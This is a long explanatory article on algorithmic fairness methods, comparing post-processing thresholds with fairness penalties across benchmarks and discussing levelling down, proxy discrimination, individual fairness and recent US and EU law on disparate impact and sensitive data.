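Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, compared fairness methods by training 11,000 models. Their main experiments used five large US census datasets to predict outcomes such as income, employment and health insurance coverage. They measured equalised odds across four racial groups. On each dataset they trained 1,000 models, using 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method with 50 random settings each. They also ran tests with two racial groups and on a survey of medical spending.

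Differences in both accuracy and fairness had confused earlier comparisons of models. Suppose an ordinary model is 82% accurate with a gap of 20 points, and a fairness-trained model is 80% accurate with a gap of 5. Neither is better on both measures, and one may have started from a stronger learning algorithm. Cruz and Hardt therefore "unprocessed" every model by choosing the group thresholds that gave the highest accuracy regardless of fairness. The resulting accuracy showed how much useful information each model's scores contained. They then took the most accurate unprocessed model and calculated new thresholds for it at every level of fairness, from its original gap down to zero.

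On all five census datasets, this one model with adjusted thresholds matched or beat every other model at every level of fairness, within the margin of error. Among the methods that change training, Agarwal's reductions approach and boosted trees with fairness constraints did best, but the reductions approach took about ten times as long to train as ordinary boosted trees.

Cruz and Hardt did not test the prejudice remover or any similar penalty. Their results also suggest that fairness methods may still help produce the score. On three of the five datasets, the model with the most accurate scores came from a fairness method. Two of these models used data preprocessed to remove correlations with race, and the third used Agarwal's grid search. Cruz and Hardt suggest that fairness methods may sometimes gain accuracy because they use more computing power.

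Thresholds also have the practical advantage that developers can add them to any classifier already in use. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, a set of eight evaluations from 2026, concentrates on them for this reason.

### When thresholds fall short

The most common obstacle is that the decision-maker doesn't know each person's group. Google had this problem with content moderation, and *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) notes that collecting group information for every prediction is often infeasible. A penalty can use this information during training without requiring it at prediction time.

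Thresholds can still help in principle. Aditya Menon and Robert Williamson showed in 2018 that, without the attribute, the best classifier compares each person's probability with a threshold that depends on how likely the person is to belong to each group. Unlike a penalty, this method requires a second model to estimate that likelihood from the person's other features, and the second model's errors would add to those of the first.

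A restricted model can also make thresholds perform badly. Suppose a lender's scorecard can contain only one yes-or-no question, half of each group would repay, and two thirds of the applicants are in group A. The lender can choose between two questions, each of which half of each group would answer "yes":

| Question | Right for A | Right for B | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of employment | 95% | 50% | 80% |
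| Past missed payments | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Ordinary training picks length of employment, which is unrelated to repayment for B. Any rule that uses it therefore gives B a true positive rate equal to its false positive rate. Equalised odds then forces A's two rates to be equal as well, and accuracy falls to 50%. Training with a fairness requirement would instead pick past missed payments, which satisfies equalised odds with 75% accuracy.

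Demographic parity doesn't cause this problem, because approving applicants by length of employment already accepts half of each group. The lender could keep that rule and be right 80% of the time. The case for fairness-aware training can therefore depend on the definition of fairness, even with the same data and model.

In 2017, Blake Woodworth and colleagues constructed examples in which adjusting a finished predictor is not optimal. Cruz and Hardt found no sign of this problem in their data, probably because boosted trees get close to the best possible probabilities on tabular data like theirs. They didn't test images or text, where their finding may not hold. In Troxell's smile-detection results, a network trained with a fairness adjustment was three points more accurate than one adjusted after training.

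### Decisions or scores?

Defrance and colleagues tested the prejudice remover and two fairret penalties against Cruz and Hardt's thresholds. They compared ten methods on six datasets and averaged the results over five random splits. The table shows how accurately decisions predicted who had public health insurance, with sex, age and race checked one at a time. Under a 10% limit, no group's rate of positive decisions could differ from the overall rate by more than a tenth of the overall rate.

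| Limit | Group thresholds | Agarwal's reductions | KL projection | Prejudice remover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 77.5% | 49.6% | Not reached | Not reached |
| 30% | 78.3% | 72.3% | Not reached | Not reached |
| 50% | 78.9% | 72.3% | 78.9% | 78.9% |

The thresholds met the strictest limit with accuracy little more than one percentage point below an ordinary network's 78.8%. The penalties didn't meet the two stricter limits at any weight that Defrance and colleagues tried. Higher weights might have met them, but these penalties act on scores rather than decisions.

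The ranking reversed when Defrance and colleagues measured the fairness of scores and used AUC instead of accuracy. The KL projection kept the ordinary network's AUC of 81.2% at every limit, while the prejudice remover had an AUC of around 80% and the thresholds only about 68–70%.

Most of that drop comes from applying thresholds rather than from fairness. Thresholds turn scores into yes-or-no answers, which discards the ranking of people on the same side of a threshold. AUC fell even at limits that the ordinary network already met. The loss still matters if a caseworker needs to see a score before making a decision. The rank-matching methods based on optimal transport would have been a better comparison for the penalties because they adjust finished scores without turning them into decisions, but the benchmark didn't include them.

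### What newer benchmarks find

Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 generally support simple methods, but none of those methods is best in every setting. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) tested seven fairness methods on 44 datasets, which gave 136 scenarios when they varied the sensitive attribute. They trained each method, plus an ordinary model for comparison, on five random splits per scenario, for a total of 5,440 models. The ranking of methods changed considerably between scenarios. In many cases a method changed accuracy or fairness by no more than one percentage point.

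Group thresholds, one of the seven methods, didn't consistently rank first. This is compatible with Cruz and Hardt's findings, because Simson and colleagues applied the thresholds to logistic regression, not to the most accurate model available, and ranked methods on one measure at a time instead of comparing accuracy at the same level of fairness. They also looked for properties of the data that predict how well a method will work. For equalised odds, the most important property overall was how easily a model could infer the sensitive attribute from the other columns.

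*Where to Intervene?* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026) is the most direct recent comparison of stages. It used four datasets, three learning algorithms and 20 random seeds, and scored each method by its distance from perfect accuracy and a gap of zero. The better of two post-processing methods beat the better of Agarwal's two methods in 79.2% of paired comparisons, and the best of three pre-processing methods, including reweighing, in 72.8%. The margins were small, averaging 0.03 and 0.02 respectively on a scale from 0 to 1.

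Angelozzi and Arcolezi trained the models on synthetic records produced under differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit what the data reveal about any individual. They suggest that this noise harms methods that must learn a correction during training, whereas post-processing adjusts the finished predictions. Post-processing could therefore have a smaller advantage on ordinary data. The fairness methods as a whole reduced the gaps between groups in positive rates and true positive rates, but widened the gap in accuracy by two percentage points on average.

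Combining fairness methods used in training with post-processing seems to add little. In *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026), the researchers trained models with a fairness method until the gap fell below a set level, then applied post-processing. On the two datasets they tried, the combination generally performed between the two methods used alone.

For images, careful ordinary training competes well with both penalties and post-processing. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) compared a range of methods, including a penalty on gaps between groups, on seven image datasets. Most of the specialised fairness methods did not reliably beat a well-tuned ordinary model. Data augmentation, which trains a model on altered copies of its images, often improved both accuracy and fairness.

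Tan and colleagues set a demanding test. They chose the ordinary model that came closest to the best accuracy seen for each group, then looked for fairness methods that reduced the accuracy gap without making either group's predictions worse. A penalty for demographic parity isn't designed to do this, and if the groups' true rates differ, it will usually lower accuracy for at least one group.

### How good is the evidence?

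Much of the evidence still comes from Adult, whose task is a poor guide to other decisions. So few women in the data earn more than $50,000 that a classifier can label nearly all women low earners and make few mistakes. Ding and colleagues released newer census data to replace Adult, and these pose a considerably different problem. For Han's ordinary network, the gap between men and women in positive predictions was 16.7 points on Adult but 9.1 on ACSIncome, one of the replacements. The gap in true positive rates was 7.9 points on Adult and 1.8 on ACSIncome. Angelozzi and Arcolezi moved the income threshold to about $38,000, the median in their sample from Utah.

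The newer data also have limits. On ACSMobility, which is about who moves house, the gap between men and women was only 0.2 points before any intervention, so removing it would hardly show that a method is useful.

Other familiar datasets have more basic faults. Cruz and Hardt avoided German credit because it has only 1,000 records, dates from 1973–1975, and is coded so that people's sex can't be recovered accurately. Friedler and colleagues had used sex as the sensitive attribute in that dataset. Cruz and Hardt also rejected COMPAS because its measurements are biased and some of its features leak information about the outcome. Yet researchers still use these datasets. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026), for example, uses Adult and COMPAS for its tests on tabular data.

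Biased labels are a more serious problem, because they can reverse the ranking of methods. Using records of 856 school students, Defrance and colleagues trained models on people's guesses about how well the students would do, then tested them against both the guesses and the students' actual results. Fairer models were less accurate on the guesses but more accurate on the actual results. The methods with the best trade-off on the guesses did worse on the actual results. The dataset is small and the actual results may contain bias too, but the experiment suggests that a method can score worse on a benchmark because it corrects prejudice in the labels.

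Weak baselines can also make a new method look better than it is. Han and colleagues found that the accuracy reported on Adult differed by up to 17 points between papers, partly because researchers prepared the data differently. Tan and colleagues found that the choice of optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model during training) and the size of its steps affected both accuracy and fairness. They criticise *FFB* for too little tuning and ABCFair for fixed settings, so the rankings of penalties in those two benchmarks may partly reflect how well the settings suited each method.

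Many papers also report a method's results at only one penalty weight, which is often not enough to show which method has the better trade-off. Some researchers have recently compared the whole curve each method produces as the weight varies, for instance by measuring the area each curve covers on a graph of accuracy against fairness.

Max Hort and colleagues proposed a simpler check in 2021, testing whether a method beats replacing some of a model's predictions at random. On Kamishima's portion of Adult, logistic regression without sex as an input was 85.0% accurate with a gap of 18.4 points. Labelling everyone a low earner would be about 76% accurate with no gap. Keeping the model's predictions for a random 27% of people and labelling the rest low earners would therefore be about 78.4% accurate with a gap of 5 points. The prejudice remover was 80.1% accurate at the same gap, less than two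 points better than random replacement.

The mutual-information penalty in Liu and colleagues' neural-network tests beats random replacement more clearly. On Adult, it reached 81.8% accuracy with a 0.7-point gap between men and women. Random replacement would reach about 75.6% accuracy at the same gap.

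## Who gains and who loses when a penalty is applied?

Fairness penalties often help the worse-off group, but their formulas don't guarantee it. A parity penalty measures the gap between groups, so it falls whether the worse-off group gains or the better-off group loses. Even when a group gains overall, some of its members can lose, especially if the model can't use the sensitive attribute and relies on features correlated with it.

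### Levelling down

Suppose a lender separately ranks 100 men and 100 women by their chance of repaying a loan. Each step down either ranking lowers the chance by half a percentage point, and it drops below 50% after the 60th man and the 40th woman. The table shows several ways to reach demographic parity. The last column shows how many more mistakes the lender should expect than with the most accurate decisions.

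| Decisions | Men approved | Women approved | Extra mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Approve more women | 60 | 60 | 2 |
| Approve fewer men | 40 | 40 | 2 |
| Do both | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| Approve nobody | 0 | 0 | 26 |

A parity penalty is zero in every row but the first, so the prediction loss determines the choice among the rest. The penalised lender takes loans away from ten men and gives loans to ten women, because doing both adds the fewest mistakes. Changing decisions about people near the 50% mark adds few mistakes because either decision is almost equally likely to be wrong.

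If the lender can afford only 100 loans, the women can't gain unless the men lose. Without that limit, the lender could approve 50 women and still 60 men, with only 0.5 extra mistakes. Refusing the ten men would then reduce inequality by making them worse off without making anyone better off, which philosophers call levelling down.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that common fairness methods level down by default. In their main example, a screening system misses more future lung cancers in Black patients than in white patients. Marking more borderline Black patients as high risk catches more of these cancers but also leads to some unnecessary scans. If a gap remains, a developer can close it by marking some white patients as low risk. This improves the system's score on equal opportunity, but the system misses more cancers in white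 patients without catching any more in Black patients.

To see how common this is, they ran Fairlearn's introductory example, which applies Agarwal's reductions approach to Adult, with deeper decision trees than usual. They required equal positive rates, equal true positive rates and equal true negative rates in turn, and each time the method raised the lower group's rate and reduced the higher group's. Reweighing in AIF360 had a similar effect. Neither method is a penalty, but any search for the most accurate model at a given gap will tend to change borderline decisions in both groups for the same reason. The original prejudice remover went further on Adult, leaving only 5% of people with a positive decision.

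Mittelstadt and colleagues also cite a 2022 study of computer vision by Dominik Zietlow and colleagues, who found that most fairness methods narrowed the gap in true positive rates by lowering the average rate for every group. None of the published methods in that study measured error rates on data held back from training. Large networks can fit their training data almost perfectly, so those data reveal little about the errors that need correcting. Reporting each group's true positive rate before and after training would reveal such losses, but researchers often report only the gap between groups.

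### Alternatives to closing the gap

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum rate for every group instead of requiring equal rates. A developer could turn this into a penalty:

sum over groups of max(0, minimum rate − group's rate)

With a minimum approval rate of 50%, the lender would approve 60 men and 50 women. Lowering the men's rate can't reduce this penalty, so it doesn't encourage leveling down. When Mittelstadt and colleagues raised the minimum on the Adult dataset by adjusting thresholds, women's positive rate rose until it matched men's, and then both rose together. For a given gap between groups, enforcing a minimum usually reduces accuracy more than enforcing ordinary parity. They plotted results only for the training data, so the experiment doesn't show how well the minimum holds for new people.

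Levelling up can also harm the people it is meant to help. If the lender approves 60 women instead of 40, about 11 of the 20 additional borrowers will fail to repay, which may be worse for them than being refused. In cancer screening, by contrast, an unnecessary scan is usually much less harmful than a missed cancer.

Another option is to penalise the highest average loss in any group. Making predictions worse for the other groups can't lower this penalty either. This follows the philosopher John Rawls's idea of judging inequalities by how they affect the worst off. But if the worst-off group is hard to predict, improving predictions for other groups doesn't lower the penalty, so the objective still has to include the ordinary loss. The penalty also relies on the labels, so if they reflect prejudice, a low loss means that the model has learned that prejudice.

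Biased labels are the best argument for parity. Suppose past loan officers wrongly recorded ten creditworthy women as bad risks and ten uncreditworthy men as good ones. Approving 50 men and 50 women, instead of 60 and 40, could then correct the officers' mistakes, and the men would lose only loans they shouldn't have received. The approval counts are the same as in the first example, so we can't tell from the counts alone whether a penalty has levelled down. Mittelstadt and colleagues themselves consider demographic parity suitable for hiring and lending when the records are probably prejudiced and nobody agrees on the right answers.

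### Discrimination by proxy

A model that doesn't receive a person's sex can still favour people whose other features are typical of men or of women. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, studied methods that use the sensitive attribute in training but not in decisions, such as Zafar's covariance constraint.

Lipton and colleagues tested Zafar's method on 2,000 made-up job applicants. In the past, the employer had hired on experience alone, and an applicant with about ten years had an even chance of being hired. Women averaged five years of experience and men 11. Women also had longer hair. (The printed formulas give the longer hair to the more experienced group, presumably by mistake.) Zafar's method raised women's hiring rate to 105% of men's by making the model favor applicants with long hair.

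For example, suppose such a model hires anyone whose years of experience plus a quarter of their hair length in centimetres total at least 14. It rejects a woman with 12 years of experience and 4 cm of hair, who scores 13, but hires a man with 8 years and 28 cm, who scores 15. In the experiment, several women with at least 12 years of experience lost jobs in this way. Separate thresholds for men and women would have given priority to the most experienced applicants of each sex.

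If the other features completely determine sex, a flexible enough model can reproduce any rule that uses sex, including separate thresholds for men and women. Lipton and colleagues argue that such a model should be no less legally suspect than one that receives sex directly. They also point out that developers have an incentive to add features that reveal sex, even if those features are irrelevant to the job.

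A test with records of about 9,000 applicants to a US master's programme gave similar results. Faculty had approved men and women at nearly equal rates, so Lipton and colleagues introduced bias by relabelling 25% of the approved women as rejected. Zafar's method then rejected 43 people in the test data whom an ordinary model would have admitted, including five women. It raised women's admission rate from 71.4% to 77.6% of men's, the highest it could reach. Separate thresholds for men and women made the rates almost equal, with accuracy less than one point below that of Zafar's method.

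*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (Fazelpour and Lipton, 2020) adds that such models could worsen the injustice they are meant to reduce once people respond to the incentives. In the hiring example, women would have a reason to conform to a stereotype.

The main defence of these methods is that everyone faces the same rule. A man and a woman with the same experience and hair length get the same decision, and the employer never has to ask an applicant's sex. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that this resembles designing a fair test in advance, which fits the ruling in *Ricci v. DeStefano*. In that case, the court ruled against a city that had discarded the results of a promotion exam because of their racial pattern.

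This defence is stronger when every feature is relevant to the job, because the model then can't reward something irrelevant like hair length. But parity may then require the model to give less weight to experience. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation*, instead propose penalising the model's reasoning, with a penalty that grows when the explanation of a person's score depends on whether the person is compared with a typical man or a typical woman who has the same label. This should discourage the model from relying on hair length, which differs so much between the typical man and woman, but it could work against a parity penalty that needs such proxies.

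### Similar people, different decisions

Individual fairness, which limits the difference between two people's predictions to a multiple of the distance between them, can conflict with demographic parity. Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, give a short argument for why this happens when a developer adjusts finished scores:

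1. The original scores depend on group membership.
2. The smallest adjustment that removes this dependence must treat some equal scores differently according to group.
3. Two people who match in everything except group can therefore get different results. The distance between them is zero, so individual fairness allows no difference.

The argument doesn't apply directly to a penalised model that never receives the sensitive attribute, because identical features always produce identical scores. Whether there is a conflict then depends on how one measures similarity. The hiring model may give similar people similar scores if hair length counts towards similarity, but it gives equally qualified people very different scores if only experience counts.

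A developer can penalise both kinds of unfairness:

prediction loss + λ₁ × group penalty + λ₂ × individual penalty

The individual penalty typically adds up the differences between similar people's scores. Nine of the 16 works that Benítez-Peña and colleagues review use some form of regularisation. Regularisation lets users choose a compromise, but the reviewers found little guidance on how to set the weights.

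Some researchers doubt that the conflict between individual fairness and parity is fundamental. Reuben Binns argued in 2020 that it may come from applying fairness measures to data that already reflect social inequality. If employers' past prejudice explains why women have less experience, one could count a woman with five years of experience as similar to a man with 11. Treating these two alike would then help both individual fairness and parity. Adding a penalty can't resolve the disagreement over what makes people similar.

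### What does the law allow?

US law gave companies a reason to use parity penalties, because decisions with a disparate impact could count as discrimination even if nobody intended to discriminate. The federal government has largely stopped enforcing this principle. In an April 2025 executive order, President Donald Trump ordered agencies to make enforcement a low priority and began the repeal of related regulations.

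Several agencies followed in 2026. The Education Department will now treat a harmful school policy as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission stopped bringing disparate-impact cases in August, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026). The health department has also dropped the standard, in a final rule described in KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026).

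The most important change for hiring came in June, when the Justice Department objected that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's guidelines pressure employers to make decisions based on race (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*). In the department's view, disparate-impact law covers only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. The commission has since sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Those guidelines are the source of the 80% rule that Zafar and colleagues wanted classifiers to meet.

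The Justice Department's opinion doesn't bind courts, the Civil Rights Act still lets workers sue over disparate impact, and some states have their own laws. But a US company now faces less risk from federal agencies if it leaves a gap between groups, and deliberately closing the gap may have become riskier. Using race or sex as an input, or setting separate thresholds, carries the clearest risk. A penalty that uses the attribute only in training is easier to defend, but an opponent could still cite it as evidence that the company intended to change results by race.

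Penalties can also help a company defend itself. Under the Justice Department's reading, someone who sues must identify an alternative practice that does less harm and serves the employer's purpose equally well. A company can train models at many penalty weights to check whether such an alternative exists before someone else finds it.

In the EU, the main difficulty is often getting the data. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of special categories of data, which include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation but not sex or age. The AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, use data in these categories when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias.

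In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of amendments to the act, which included extending the exception to other AI systems. Manis (2026), in *Bilanciare competitività e tutele nel Digital Omnibus sull'Intelligenza artificiale*, describes the package as an attempt to simplify the rules. The EU Council gave final approval to an amended version in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The adopted wording may differ from the proposal, so developers of lower-risk systems should check it. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes largely cosmetic and argues that they mainly bought time.

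The exception suits penalties better than separate thresholds for ethnic groups, because thresholds would require every applicant's ethnicity for as long as the company used the model. But permission to use the data doesn't make every correction lawful. Mittelstadt and colleagues note that US courts have repeatedly accepted levelling down. In 1971, for example, the Supreme Court let Jackson, Mississippi, close its public swimming pools instead of integrating them. EU law gives more weight to whether people have equal opportunities in practice, so a penalty that only takes positive decisions away may be harder to defend there.

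### Buyl and De Bie's eight objections

Buyl and De Bie have also criticised their own field. In *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (preprint 2022, published 2024), they list eight limitations that better algorithms can't remove, but they still regard fairness methods as useful parts of a broader solution.

Police records show who was arrested, not who committed a crime, and police watch some groups more closely than others. This undermines penalties for equal opportunity and equalised odds, which treat arrest labels as ground truth. A demographic parity penalty doesn't use the labels, but the prediction loss it is added to does.

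The groups that a penalty compares can be crude. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, yet women had the higher admission rate in most of the departments that Buyl and De Bie show. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. A penalty on the overall gap would push toward admitting more women, while a penalty on the gap within each department might push toward admitting fewer. Penalties also require fixed categories, although disability varies greatly and people may report their ethnicity differently at different times.

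Every method that measures gaps between groups needs sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity or sexuality. People may not trust a company with this information, and its exposure can put them in danger. Penalties are less affected than separate thresholds, because a sample of volunteers may be enough for training, while separate thresholds require the group of every person being classified.

A 2018 survey listed 20 definitions of fairness for yes-or-no classifiers alone, and many of them conflict. A developer who adds a penalty must choose one and decide how much weight to give it relative to accuracy.

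Developers can penalise only the biases they think to measure. One technology worker told researchers, "you'll know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell online". New gaps can appear after release, when the applicant pool changes. Correcting these gaps with a penalty means retraining the model, which is slower than adjusting thresholds.

A fairness method that suits one situation may not suit another, and developers have found toolkits hard to adapt to their own systems. In addition, a penalty weight that works well on one dataset may do almost nothing on another.

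A penalty has limited power over the whole decision, because people who use the classifier's score can bring back the gap that the penalty removed. In an experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, people saw an algorithm's risk estimates before judging defendants. On average, they rated black defendants as riskier than the algorithm did and white defendants as less risky. This matters particularly for penalties, since one of the best reasons to use them is that they leave a score for people to interpret.

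A company can abuse fairness methods by choosing the fairness definition, groups or labels that make its model look best, or by using the need for sensitive data as an excuse for surveillance. It can also advertise a penalty value close to zero while its decisions remain very unequal.
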